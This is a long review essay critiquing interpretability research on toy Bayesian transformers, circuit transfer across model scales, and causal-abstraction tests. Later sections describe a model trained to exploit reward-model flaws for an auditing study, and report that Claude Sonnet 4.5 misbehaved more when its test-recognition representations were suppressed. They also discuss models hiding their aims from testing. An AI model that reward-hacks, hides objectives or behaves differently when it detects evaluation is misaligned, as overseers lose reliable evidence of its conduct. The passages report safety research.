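The MLP's score suggests that it learned nothing from the earlier pairs. A network that ignored them and gave each of the 20 symbols a probability of 1/20 would always have an entropy of 4.32 bits. If every input were new, its average error over 19 predictions would be 1.11 bits, whereas the MLP's was 1.85. But the paper's graphs show some inputs occurring twice in a sequence, although according to its text inputs never repeat. After a repeat, the ideal entropy is zero because the answer has already appeared, so the error of a network that ignores the pairs is the full 4.32 bits. If the researchers chose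 each input at random, about a third would be repeats, and that network's average error would be about 1.85 bits, the same as the MLP's.

If the sequences did contain repeats, the result also matters for the theory of three abilities. A network that meets an old input has to look up that input's partner. According to the theory, LSTMs lack this ability, yet the LSTM had an error of only 0.009 bits. Perhaps an LSTM can look up a partner among 20 symbols but not among the 256 used in associative recall, in which case LSTMs would have the ability but with limited capacity.

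### Longer sequences

A network might learn a method that works only for sequences of the length it was trained on. To check for this, Agarwal and colleagues ran the hidden Markov transformer on longer sequences. Its average error rose from 0.000075 bits at the training length to 0.0125 bits with 30 predictions and 0.0288 bits with 50. The transformer was still far more accurate than the MLP, whose error was about 0.40 bits on the longest sequences.

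They say that the error grows smoothly, with no jump past the training length, and take this as strong evidence that the network uses a general method it can repeat at any position. The averages make the smoothness hard to believe. A transformer of this type can't look ahead, so it should do as well on the first 20 predictions of a long sequence as on a short one. Those 20 therefore add almost nothing to the average over 30, and predictions 21 to 30 must average about 0.037 bits of error, roughly 500 times as much as the first 20. Predictions 31 to 50 average about 0.053 bits, only a little worse. Most of the deterioration comes soon after the twentieth prediction.

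This isn't surprising, because the network learns a separate list of numbers for each position, and training never adjusted the lists for positions beyond the training length. The network's method still works reasonably well at those unfamiliar positions, better than a memorised 20-step recipe would be expected to.

The researchers also trained a version of the transformer without attention in its top two layers. Its error was 0.0016 bits at the length used in training, but 0.555 bits at 30 predictions and 1.79 bits at 50. This experiment is more informative than switching the heads off after training, because the network could learn another method, and it learned one that worked for short sequences. Two networks can therefore give nearly ideal answers on one test while using methods different enough that their results diverge on another.

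### The proposed mechanism

Agarwal and colleagues describe three stages in the transformer's calculation. The first layer sets up a separate direction for each symbol. The middle layers then rule out hypotheses that conflict with the evidence, and the late layers represent the remaining uncertainty more precisely.

The evidence for the first stage comes from the keys, the lists of numbers that an attention head uses to decide where to look. The closer two keys are to perpendicular, the easier it is to attend to one without the other. On the paper's measure, zero means exactly perpendicular. The keys in the bijection network scored 0.052, compared with 0.082 for random vectors with 192 numbers. But random directions in d dimensions should score about √(2/(πd)), which is 0.058 for d = 192, so the trained keys are only slightly closer to perpendicular than chance. In the hidden Markov network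 the keys scored 0.061, and chance for 256 dimensions is 0.050, so they are further from perpendicular than chance. The paper's baseline may come from vectors of some other kind. If it doesn't, these scores provide little evidence for a specially constructed frame.

Ablations provide better evidence that the first layer matters. Removing one of its heads did far more damage than removing any other, while many later heads were partly redundant. Removing any whole layer increased the error more than tenfold, but ten times 0.003 bits is only 0.03 bits, less than half of the smallest step in the staircase. Ablation can also do harm by giving later layers abnormal inputs, and the results don't show whether the important head holds a list of hypotheses or something else the later layers need.

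For the middle layers, the researchers measured how closely a head's queries, the lists of numbers it compares with each key, matched its keys. Early layers spread their attention widely, whereas deep layers concentrated it on a few keys, which the researchers take to represent the hypotheses still possible. This pattern is consistent with eliminating hypotheses, but a head might concentrate its attention for another reason, such as finding the earlier occurrence of a repeated input.

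The evidence for the last stage is a plot of attention outputs, with each point coloured by the ideal entropy. After 100,000 training steps the low-entropy points were still bunched together. By 150,000 steps the points lay along a smooth curve in order of entropy, although attention patterns had hardly changed. But when no input repeats, the ideal entropy depends only on how many pairs the network has seen, so ordering the points by entropy also orders them by position, and a network that merely counted pairs could produce the same plot. Comparing points at the same position but with different entropies would distinguish the two explanations, and hidden Markov sequences contain many such points. It is also unclear which output was plotted, because the caption describes each point as a "head output or block attention output – whichever you used".

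The researchers also used probes to test which parts of each layer make the ideal entropy easier for a linear probe to read. They attribute most of the improvement to the layers of neurons, and conclude that attention fetches information while the neurons do the calculations. Their caption gives the sign of the plotted quantity two opposite meanings, so readers can't tell from it whether a positive bar is an improvement. Even a clear improvement would not show that the network used the information.

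Mamba's final activations on the hidden Markov task form five clusters, one for each hidden state. This is notable if the network had to infer the states from the symbols, but expected if it was trained on labels for the correct state, since it then had five possible answers.

In a further test, the researchers changed the names of the hidden states, so that state 1 became state 4 and so on, and found that the error stayed the same. They conclude that the network doesn't attach meanings to particular names. But they had drawn the training processes so that every naming was equally likely, which made a renamed process just another example. A network with a separate method for each name would also have passed if it had learned all of them well.

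### When equal entropy hides a wrong answer

The main measure has a more basic weakness, because very different predictions can have the same entropy. By the eleventh prediction, for example, ten outputs have been ruled out and ten remain. The ideal network gives each of the remaining ten a probability of 0.1. Another network might instead give 0.1 to each of the ten that have been ruled out. Both predictions have an entropy of log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, so the second network has an error of zero.

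A trained network is very unlikely to do this, because the training penalty for giving the right symbol no probability is infinite. But that reason depends on the penalty, not on the entropy. Agarwal and colleagues now accept that matching entropies are "necessary but not sufficient", though they still argue that the structure of their tasks makes entropy a good guide. They have added the direct comparisons of probabilities needed to support the claim.

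The total variation distance is the share of probability that would have to move to turn the network's prediction into the ideal one. It was 0.027 for new inputs in the bijection task and 0.018 for hidden Markov models. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one set of probabilities approximates another, was 0.00082 and 0.00011 respectively.

The paper says that it measures the divergence from the network to the ideal, but in that direction the result is infinite if the network gives any probability to an impossible symbol, as a standard transformer always does. Presumably the researchers calculated it the other way round or left out the impossible symbols. The divergence and distance reported for hidden Markov models also conflict, so they can't both be averages over the same predictions. By Pinsker's inequality, the distance can be at most the square root of half the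 divergence. That limit is 0.0074 here, but the paper gives a distance of 0.018.

Still, a distance of two or three per cent is small, and a network like the hopeless one could not achieve it. It is reasonable to accept that these transformers give nearly ideal probabilities, but not to rely on the third decimal place.

### One answer, several methods

Correct probabilities are not enough to show how the network calculated them. In the bijection task without repeats, the ideal answer is to give equal probability to every symbol that hasn't yet appeared as an output. A program that does this matches Bayes' rule exactly without evaluating any of the 2.4 × 10¹⁸ hypotheses.

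A transformer could follow the rule with a single attention head that looks back at all the earlier outputs and lowers the score of each. An LSTM can't look back, so it has to keep a running record of which symbols have already been used. The two would make the same predictions, but they would respond differently if someone hid the fifth pair after they had read it. The LSTM would still have that output in its record, but the transformer would treat it as available again.

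In one place, Agarwal and colleagues limit their claim to the function that the transformer computes from input to output. The three-stage account goes beyond that claim and needs separate evidence, some of which activation patching could supply. One could run the network on two sequences that are identical except that output 7 has appeared in the first and output 12 in the second. If the middle layers store a list of eliminated outputs, copying their activations from the first sequence to the second should make the network treat 7 as impossible and 12 as available.

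*Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) makes more use of interventions, to test how the parts of a proposed mechanism depend on each other. The transformers were trained to infer a hidden common cause from what they observe. The results support the view that the network has a shared internal measure of belief, which it converts to the ideal probabilities in different contexts. The study also reports that, in its set-up, known theorems about what data can reveal rule out recovering the exact causal role of one of the hidden variables, however much access researchers have.

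### What a known answer can validate

A task with a known answer makes failure easy to detect. Dalal and colleagues showed this by testing whether a transformer can choose between types of rule as well as apply one. Half of their sequences used an arbitrary bijection on 16 symbols, and the other half used a rotation, which adds the same number to every input and wraps around to 0 after 15. An arbitrary bijection would rarely match a rotation by chance, so Bayes' rule gives the rotations a probability of 0.94 after two input-output pairs that fit a rotation, and 0.995 after three.

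A transformer with 2.8 million weights learned this with an average error of 0.12 bits when the symbols were ordinary numbers. The researchers then gave the symbols new meanings in every sequence and put their order in a header. The ideal answer was the same, but the error rose to 1.28 bits, and the transformer failed to recognise rotations at all. A model 112 times as large also failed. A network whose symbols kept one fixed new meaning throughout training had an error of only 0.009 bits, so the unfamiliar symbols themselves did not cause the failure.

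Because the correct answer is known, the experiment shows exactly where the network stops being able to choose between rules, without any theory of how the network works inside. Tests on ordinary numbers alone might have suggested that it could choose between rules in general. Relabelling is a hard test here because, unlike in the hidden Markov experiment, the network has to work out the order again each time.

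Researchers can also use known answers to check a method of reading activations. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (2026) describes earlier work that trained a linear probe to read the ideal probabilities of the hidden states from a transformer's residual stream. These probabilities are a much better target than a person's labels because researchers can measure the probe's error exactly. But training the probe requires these probabilities, so this method can't recover a network's beliefs when nobody knows what they should be.

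Erramilli tested ten methods of measuring a transformer's beliefs by how well a controller could use each one to steer them. The transformer tracked two hidden Markov models at once, and the controller steered its belief about one of them. Methods that measured this belief with larger errors also controlled it with larger errors (a rank correlation of 0.95). Steering could bring the target belief closer to the desired value while disturbing the belief about the other process, which should have stayed where it was. In a deployed language model, a researcher who didn't know about the second belief would have counted the same intervention as a success.

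## From small networks to deployed models

Most of the networks with known answers have only a few million weights. Findings from them help someone who runs a commercial language model only if they carry over to a network thousands of times larger. Nobody has a rule like the Reynolds number for circuits, though there are candidate rules for simpler properties of networks.

### What would have to match

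A similarity law has to specify which quantities must match, which results then carry over, and when the law fails. For wings, the Reynolds number must match, the lift coefficient then carries over, and the law fails at speeds where air compresses.

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* compares the settings of a training run with the Reynolds number, because both allow rough predictions without solving the full equations. Its simplest example uses the learning rate and the batch size, which is the number of training examples a network processes before each weight update. Doubling both and taking half as many steps often leads the weights along nearly the same path. A run of 10,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.1 and batches of 256 should resemble a run of 5,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.2 and batches of 512. Both runs train the same network, so the example doesn't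 relate a small network to a large one.

A rule for width, roughly the number of neurons in a layer, does connect small networks to large ones. The best learning rate normally falls as a network gets wider. Theorists write the learning rate as

η = η₀ × width^c

and ask which exponents c keep training under control as the width grows without limit. Every workable choice has one of two outcomes: the features stay frozen during training, or they develop. With the choice that lets them develop, called μP, the best η₀ hardly changes with width. A developer can therefore find it on cheap, narrow models and use it for the full-size one. This is a genuine case of small-scale tests guiding a large design, and it works better than the theory, which concerns unlimited width, can yet explain. But what carries over is a training setting, not an account of what any head does.

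*Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) reports that the loss curves of models of different sizes fall on a single curve throughout training when each model's compute and loss are rescaled to equal 1 at the end. When the learning rate decreases during training, the curves differ by less than repeated runs of one model do. The match breaks down if the training settings are scaled badly, so a mismatch is a useful warning sign. Still, two networks can have the same loss and compute their answers differently, as the transformer and the LSTM probably did in the bijection task.

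Interpretability needs internal activity to match between small and large networks, and *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (2023) comes closest to showing such a match. Early in training, wide networks had the same loss, made the same predictions on individual test inputs and had consistent internal representations, even when their widths differed. On a simple image task the predictions agreed throughout training, but on language modelling and a harder image task the differences grew. Some of the difference was random variation between networks, which averaging several networks' predictions removes. But averaged groups of narrow networks still did worse than one wide network, so narrow networks also differ systematically from wide ones.

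Many theorists think of a finite network as an approximation of an infinitely large one, much as a weather forecast on a coarse grid approximates one on a fine grid. If they are right, a small network might also approximate a large one, with less detail. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* calls this idea the Discretization Hypothesis and acknowledges that nobody has made it precise or proved it. Width can't be the only quantity that matters, because a network of unlimited width can fit a fixed dataset perfectly and no longer shows how loss depends on a model's size. Theorists therefore also study limits in which the ratio of data to weights stays fixed.

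A law for circuits would probably have to require that the small network and the deployed model match in this ratio, in their training data and in the design of their attention layers. It would also have to specify what carries over from one to the other, since two models could use the same algorithm with different attention heads.

### The wind-tunnel geometry in language models

In *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) checked language models for three patterns they had reported in the small networks of their Bayesian wind tunnels. In the last layer of those networks, the values (the lists of numbers that an attention head copies from the positions it attends to) lay close to a line, ordered by the network's uncertainty. The other two patterns were keys nearly perpendicular to one another and attention that narrowed from layer to layer.

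The researchers ran 75 prompts on mixed subjects through each model and found the two directions along which the last layer's values varied most. If the values lie close to a line, these directions account for nearly all the variation. The researchers then used only mathematics prompts, expecting the values to lie closer to a line because one subject should call for fewer kinds of inference. The table gives results for seven of the nine models. Its last column shows how much attention entropy fell between the first layer and the last.

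| Model | Two directions, mixed prompts | Two directions, mathematics | Narrowing of attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 99.7% | 99.9% | 82% |
| Phi-2 | 60.6% | 63.5% | 86% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 51.4% | 73.6% | 31% |
| Pythia-12B | about 19% | about 90% | uneven |
| Mistral-7B | 15–20% | about 80% | 20–30% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.1% | 48.1% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 14.1% | 39.1% | 5% |

According to the paper's introduction, prompts on one subject consistently bring the share to about 70–95%, but only four of the nine models reached 70%. One of them, Pythia-410M, was already near 100% on mixed prompts. Its leading direction alone accounted for less of the variation on mathematics (58.0%) than on mixed prompts (79.6%), the opposite of what the researchers expected. Another passage gives these figures as 81% for mathematics and 12–25% for mixed prompts, so this model's results are hard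 to interpret.

The prompts should also fall along the line in order of uncertainty. On mixed prompts, the rank correlation between a prompt's position along the leading direction and the model's uncertainty about the next word was 0.32 for Pythia-410M, 0.34 for Phi-2 and 0.59 for Llama. The signs differ between models, but the sign of such a direction is arbitrary. On mathematics, the correlations were 0.14, 0.16 and 0.51. With 75 prompts, chance alone would produce a correlation larger than 0.23 about one time in 20, so on mathematics only Llama gives good evidence of an ordering.

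The result for keys is even weaker. By the paper's formula, random directions in a network of Pythia-410M's width should score about 0.025, where zero means exactly perpendicular. The trained keys scored 0.11–0.13, so they are less perpendicular than random directions. Agarwal and colleagues still report an improvement, because the keys scored 0.35–0.45 before training. That starting figure is puzzling, since independent random weights should also score about 0.025.

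Another experiment tested whether the models use the leading direction when they learn from a prompt. Each prompt labelled up to eight words as positive or negative ("happy is positive"), with some labels wrong, and then gave a new word. The researchers calculated the ideal uncertainty with Bayes' rule. In Qwen2.5-7B, the reading along the leading direction had a rank correlation of 0.79 with this ideal, and the reading moved steadily as the number of examples grew. The correlations for Phi-2, Pythia-410M and Llama were between about 0.65 and 0.80. The pattern survived when the researchers replaced words with unrelated symbols, and it disappeared when they shuffled the labels or hid the examples. This experiment is the paper's best evidence, because the format of the prompts can't explain the result.

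The models' stated probabilities were much less impressive. Their average error in uncertainty ranged from 0.23 bits for Qwen to 0.59 bits for DeepSeek-V2-Lite. If the ideal uncertainty is about the next label, as a comparison with the models' predictions seems to require, it never falls below 0.70 bits, even after eight identical labels. A model that ignored every example and always gave an uncertainty of 1 bit would therefore be wrong by at most 0.30 bits, less than the average error of every model except Qwen.

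DeepSeek-V2-Lite's leading direction had almost no relation to the ideal uncertainty (0.03). This model compresses its keys and values into a shared list of 512 numbers, which the researchers think explains the weak relation. An earlier DeepSeek model with ordinary attention narrowed its attention by 51%, which fits their explanation. But V2-Lite also routes each piece of text through only some of its neurons, so compression is not the only difference between the two models.

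### Removing the entropy direction

So far this evidence comes from recordings. Agarwal and colleagues also intervened, in Pythia-410M alone. With u as the leading direction, of length 1, they replaced each value v with

v − (v·u)u

This subtraction sets the reading along u to zero. They report that it nearly eliminated the correlation between the reading and the model's uncertainty, while subtracting a random direction left the correlation almost unchanged. But a reading fixed at zero can't correlate with anything, so this result mostly confirms that the subtraction worked.

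If the model used this direction to keep track of uncertainty, removing it should have made the model's estimates worse. Agarwal and colleagues removed it at five of the 24 layers at once, and the error and the correlation with the Bayesian answer changed by less than 1%. Removing random directions at the same layers slightly improved both. They conclude that the direction reflects the inference but does not carry it out.

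The small-scale account therefore failed its one direct test in a language model, at least in its simple form, in which a single direction is responsible for the behaviour. The failure may not be final, because the other 19 layers kept their values and later components may have compensated. Pythia-410M also had the largest error of the four models that showed the pattern, so there was little accurate behaviour to disrupt. Qwen2.5-7B would be a better subject for the same experiment.

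### A circuit that persists

Following one circuit through models of different sizes makes it easier to judge whether findings transfer. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges, Hanna and colleagues traced the circuit for the two-name task ("John gave a drink to") in Pythia models with 160 million to 2.8 billion weights. Pythia is a family of open models trained on the same data, with 154 saved snapshots of each.

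The heads that copy the right name appeared after a model had read about 2 to 8 billion tokens (pieces of text), regardless of its size. But individual heads changed function during training. In the 160-million-weight model, one head began copying names after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped after 30 billion. Other heads took over, and the model's performance held up.

Tigges and colleagues then tested whether the algorithm had changed too. They ablated the heads responsible for each step and divided the effect by that of ablating everything that could influence the same target. The heads that write the answer accounted for over 70% of the effect in all the models, and those responsible for the earlier steps generally accounted for over half. These scores stayed fairly steady even as different heads took over the steps.

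The algorithm carried over quite well between models, but the locations and number of its components did not. Larger models used larger circuits. Only the smallest model lacked the heads that detect a repeated name. Heads that suppress repeated names help Pythia models with this task but hurt GPT-2 small's performance.

Tigges and colleagues started from an already well-known algorithm and measured how much of each model's behaviour it explained. An unfamiliar mechanism could account for some of the rest. The tasks were also easy enough for small models to solve, and harder tasks may have more possible solutions.

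*Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) uses a small model to predict which circuit a larger model uses for a task. The method takes scores for how much each component of the small model matters to the task, and learns which components of the larger model correspond to them. Across two model families and six tasks, the predicted circuits often reproduced the larger model's behaviour. The method worked best from a Llama-3 model with 1 billion weights to one with 3 billion, and less well over bigger gaps in size and in Qwen-2.5. A threefold increase in size is modest, but the study tests transfer in the right way, by checking the predicted circuit against the larger model's behaviour.

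### A mechanism that loses its importance

Language models can pick up a task from examples in a prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) proposed that induction heads account for most of this ability. Given "Wilbur Wright … Wilbur", an induction head finds the word that followed the first "Wilbur" and raises its score as the next word. The evidence was strong for small models made only of attention layers, but the paper describes its evidence for large models as mainly correlational.

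An induction head doesn't seem enough for a prompt such as "hot: cold, tall: short, wide:", because "wide" has not appeared earlier in the prompt. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output represents the task. To find function-vector heads, they averaged each head's output over prompts for one task, such as giving opposites. They then inserted the average into a prompt whose example answers they had shuffled, and measured how much this raised the probability of the right answer.

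Yin and Steinhardt ablated induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. In the smallest model, the two types mattered about equally. In larger models, the function-vector heads mattered more, and the gap widened with size. Some heads score highly on both measures, so they also ablated induction heads while sparing the 2% of heads with the highest function-vector scores. In models with over a billion weights, this did about as little harm as ablating random heads.

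Like the early tests of thin wings, the small-model experiments may have been correct about the scale they tested. But the studies also used different measures. The 2022 paper measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, while Yin and Steinhardt measured accuracy on tasks with ten examples. Induction heads do affect the first measure in larger models. Yin and Steinhardt consider the difference in measures the main reason for the conflicting conclusions, so a similarity law would have to specify the measure of behaviour as well as the model.

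They also found heads that began as induction heads and later became function-vector heads, but none that changed in the other direction. A correct description of such a head in a partly trained model could therefore be out of date by the end of training.

### Differences between architectures

Venkatesh (2026) argues in *Architecture, Not Scale* that model size matters less than the design of the attention layers. The paper compares Pythia, in which every head has its own keys and values, with Qwen2.5, in which groups of heads share them. The table shows how many ablations it took to cause 80% of the possible damage on three tasks.

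| Model | Two-name task | Repeated random text | Recalling facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

Venkatesh infers that large deployed models, many of which share keys and values, may be easier to analyse than people assume. It would be a mistake to draw that conclusion from the table without checking what a single ablation removes.

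In Qwen2.5-1.5B, six heads share each set of keys and values, so removing one set affects all six, whereas removing one set in Pythia affects only one head.

The location of the damage suggests another explanation. In Qwen2.5-1.5B and 7B, the critical head was in the first layer for both the two-name task and factual recall. A head that every task needs would produce this result. Venkatesh's control doesn't test this explanation because it removed heads from the middle layers. He acknowledges that the two families also differ in training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of sharing.

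In one of his experiments, removing the whole first attention layer cut factual recall by 36% in Qwen2.5-0.5B, but by 97% in the 1.5B model and 93% in the 7B model. If this pattern holds, a study of the 0.5B model would miss what the larger models depend on, and a smooth correction for size would not fix the error.

*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) found different mechanisms in models with different architectures and about a billion weights each. It warns that if such differences persist at 70 billion weights and above, a circuit found in one company's model would not carry over to another's. A broader regularity shared by models of one type might carry over instead. For example, the paper hypothesizes that models which route text through selected neurons build their circuits on heads that attend to the previous token.

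Researchers can also study a large model directly instead of starting with a small one. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) examined how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, picks the letter of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. Activation patching and related methods worked at this size and identified a small set of heads and neuron layers. Some heads seemed to represent an answer's position in the list. But when the researchers replaced A, B, C and D with random labels, position explained only part of the heads' behaviour.

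### Searching for a planted flaw

An incomplete explanation might still help someone find a fault. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested this at Anthropic in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a language model to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scored its answers, for example by putting chocolate into recipes where it didn't belong. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing about this training.

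Three teams had the model's weights and its training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth could only send the model text and read its replies, and it failed. This result is encouraging but weak evidence that examining the model's internals helped the teams succeed. The successful teams could also search the training data, which described the planted flaws. If exactly one team was going to fail for unrelated reasons, the team without access had a one-in-four chance of being that team. A fairer test would give every team the same data and vary only access to the weights.

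When researchers deliberately train a flaw into a model in a realistic setting, they know what an audit should find, so they can tell if it missed something. But this doesn't establish how often an audit would miss a flaw that arose by itself, which might leave fewer traces than a planted one.

Anthropic has also used internal analysis before releasing a model. Its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), which describes the model's safety tests, reports that researchers found internal representations related to recognising a test. When they suppressed some of these, the model misbehaved more often in some tests. Behavioural tests alone would have made the model look somewhat better than it was. Anthropic was reporting on its own product, and outsiders can't repeat the experiment without the weights.

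### Comparisons with simpler methods

Internal analysis can work and still be less useful than a simpler method. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) used two of Google's open Gemma models to compare methods for detecting whether a text involves a concept and for steering a model to bring a concept into its answers. Another language model rated how well each steered answer included the concept, followed the user's instruction and read as fluent text. An answer had to do reasonably well on all three to score highly, so a model that wrote only about the Golden Gate Bridge would not.

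Prompting the model worked best for steering, followed by further training. Taking the difference between two average activations worked best for detection, and Sofroniew and colleagues used the same kind of direction for emotions. Sparse autoencoders did worse than these simple methods on both tasks, even though the concepts came from lists of autoencoder features.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar result on a practical problem, detecting harmful requests. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) reported in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* that ordinary linear probes on the activations did better than probes on sparse autoencoder features, especially on kinds of request absent from the training examples. The team then gave sparse autoencoders lower priority. The result is self-reported, but the team had invested heavily in the method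 and had no obvious reason to make it look bad.

Both comparisons tested concepts that the researchers could name in advance, because a probe has to be trained on a known concept. Defenders of sparse autoencoders can reasonably say that the method is meant to suggest concepts nobody has named. The audit of a hidden objective is closer to that use, but it did not compare teams that had autoencoders with otherwise equally equipped teams that lacked them.

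### The dispute over aims

In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei set the demanding target that interpretability should reliably detect most model problems by 2027. He compares the finished tool to a brain scan. Developers would scan a model, treat the problems they found and scan it again. His main reason is that a model might hide its aims in conversation, and no amount of behavioural testing could rule this out.

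Google DeepMind's interpretability team has moved towards narrower goals. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda and colleagues propose choosing problems that matter for safety, measuring progress on concrete tasks, and trying the simplest method first. Nanda had already argued that interpretability would not reliably find deceptive AI, but could be one safeguard among several. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* describes a recent split between an ambitious camp, which hopes for a full explanatory theory, and a pragmatic camp, which is interested mainly in targeted interventions.

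The disagreement is partly about how low the error rate has to be. If an internal check and a behavioural test each miss 20% of dangerous models, and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss only 4%, so even a mediocre check would help a lot. But if both tend to miss the same models, together they could miss nearly 20%. Someone who expects models to hide their aims has reason to worry about this case and to want a check that is reliable by itself.

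Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott doubt that anyone will build such a check by analyzing networks piece by piece. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), they argue that complex systems often can't be reduced to a few mechanisms a person could understand, and that years of work have produced little of practical value. They prefer to study and control patterns across a whole network. Their argument doesn't rule out all internal measurement, since probes and steering can work without an account of every component.

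Evidence from larger models partly supports each side of the dispute over full reverse engineering. Chinchilla's answer-choosing heads and the changing role of induction heads suggest that a complete explanation would be hard to obtain and harder to reuse. The two-name circuit suggests that some algorithms do recur, and if Cammarata is right that most neurons have one main function, full reverse engineering may be more feasible than its critics think. Developers don't need to wait for the dispute to end. A probe for harmful requests is useful now if it catches more of them than a method that needs fewer resources, whether or not anyone can explain the rest of the network.

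## Why several explanations can fit the same experiments

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network's behaviour has only one correct explanation, using networks small enough to search thoroughly. In one network with only six hidden neurons, they found more than 45,000 explanations that passed standard tests, most of them incompatible with one another. Researchers often write that they have found "the circuit" for a task, as if there were only one, and the paper collects examples of this wording.

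### Matching an algorithm to a network

An explanation of this kind pairs a simple algorithm with a matching that assigns each of the algorithm's variables to a part of the network. For the two-name task, one variable might record which name occurs twice, and a researcher might match it with a group of attention heads. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if changing a variable always gives the same result as changing the matched part of the network. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, connect such tests with interventionism, the philosophical view that X directly causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y while everything else stayed fixed.

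The usual test is an interchange intervention, in which the researcher does activation patching on the algorithm as well as the network:

1. Choose two inputs, a base and a source.
2. Run the algorithm on the source and note the value of one variable.
3. Run the algorithm on the base, but set that variable to the noted value, and record the output.
4. Do the same in the network, by copying the matched part's activations from the source run into the base run.
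5. Check whether the two outputs agree.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of base–source pairs for which the algorithm and the network give the same output after the swap, so a score of 1 means they agreed on every pair tested.

### Two ways to compute exclusive-or

Exclusive-or is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. One algorithm for it checks whether at least one input is true and whether both are, and returns true if at least one is but not both. Another checks whether only the first input is true and whether only the second is, and returns true if either check succeeds. The table gives the intermediate values, with 1 for true and 0 for false.

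| Inputs | Either | Both | First only | Second only | Output of both algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

There are no other inputs, so comparing outputs can't separate the two algorithms, but an interchange intervention can. Suppose a network solves the task with two internal parts, and the base input is (1, 0) and the source input is (0, 1). If the parts compute "either" and "both", each has the same value on both inputs, so copying one part's value from the source to the base leaves the output at 1. If they compute "first only" and "second only", copying the value of "first only" replaces a 1 with a 0, which makes both parts 0 and changes the output to 0.

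The wrong algorithm can still get a fair score. If the network computes "either" and "both", and a researcher matches "either" with "first only", the outputs agree for 10 of the 16 base–source pairs, an accuracy of 0.625. Every other pairing of a network part with one of the wrong algorithm's variables gives the same accuracy. Four of the ten agreements are automatic because the base and the source are the same input in those pairs.

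### Counting explanations

This network has exactly one part for each variable, which is rare in trained networks. Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute exclusive-or and searched it in two ways. The network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output.

In the circuit-first search, they ran every possible sub-network with the rest of the network removed and kept the 85 circuits that always gave the right answer. For each circuit, they looked for ways to read its neurons as logic gates, such as "and" or "or", that were consistent with the recorded activations. They found 535.8 readings per circuit on average, or about 45,500 in all.

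In the algorithm-first search, they took two algorithms for exclusive-or and looked for groups of neurons that matched the algorithms' variables with an interchange accuracy of 1. They found 159 such matchings, including some for each algorithm.

Most of the total comes from the circuit-first search, where the readings had to fit only recordings, which is a loose requirement. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 for (0, 0), 0.4 for (0, 1), 0.5 for (1, 0) and 1 for (1, 1). If the researcher counts anything above 0.2 as true, the neuron computes "either". With a threshold of 0.45 it copies the first input, and with 0.8 it computes "both". These choices multiply across neurons. Méloux and colleagues list 24 readings of one circuit from another network of the same size. One of its neurons is an "or" gate with a threshold of 0.777 and a "first but not second" gate with a threshold of 0.987.

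The interchange test was much stricter. Méloux and colleagues tried 56 formulas for exclusive-or on that second network, and only four had a perfect matching. All four use "either" and "both" or their opposites, and none has the form "first only, or second only". Two of them, "not both, and either" and "not (both or neither)", were matched with the same neurons, so they differ only in whether a neuron's state is labelled "both" or "not both". The other two add a redundant step. The interventions narrowed down the algorithm fairly well in this network, but they were less successful at locating it, because two different neurons were each a valid match for "either".

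When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. The circuit-first figures are underestimates because the researchers skipped circuits that used most of the network. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect matching. The researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

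These results are experimental rather than proven in general, and nobody can search a language model this way. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell with each added gate, up to four. A language model performs a huge number of tasks with the same neurons, so fewer explanations may fit it. But Méloux and colleagues say that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger models has to demonstrate it.

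### When the matching does the work

Trained networks often spread a variable over many neurons. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a network that learned to answer "yes" if the objects matched in both of two pairs or in neither. Psychologists had proposed an algorithm that checks each pair and then compares the results. In earlier work, Geiger and others could not match the algorithm's variables with separate groups of neurons. But when they rotated the space of a layer's activations, the variables appeared along the new axes.

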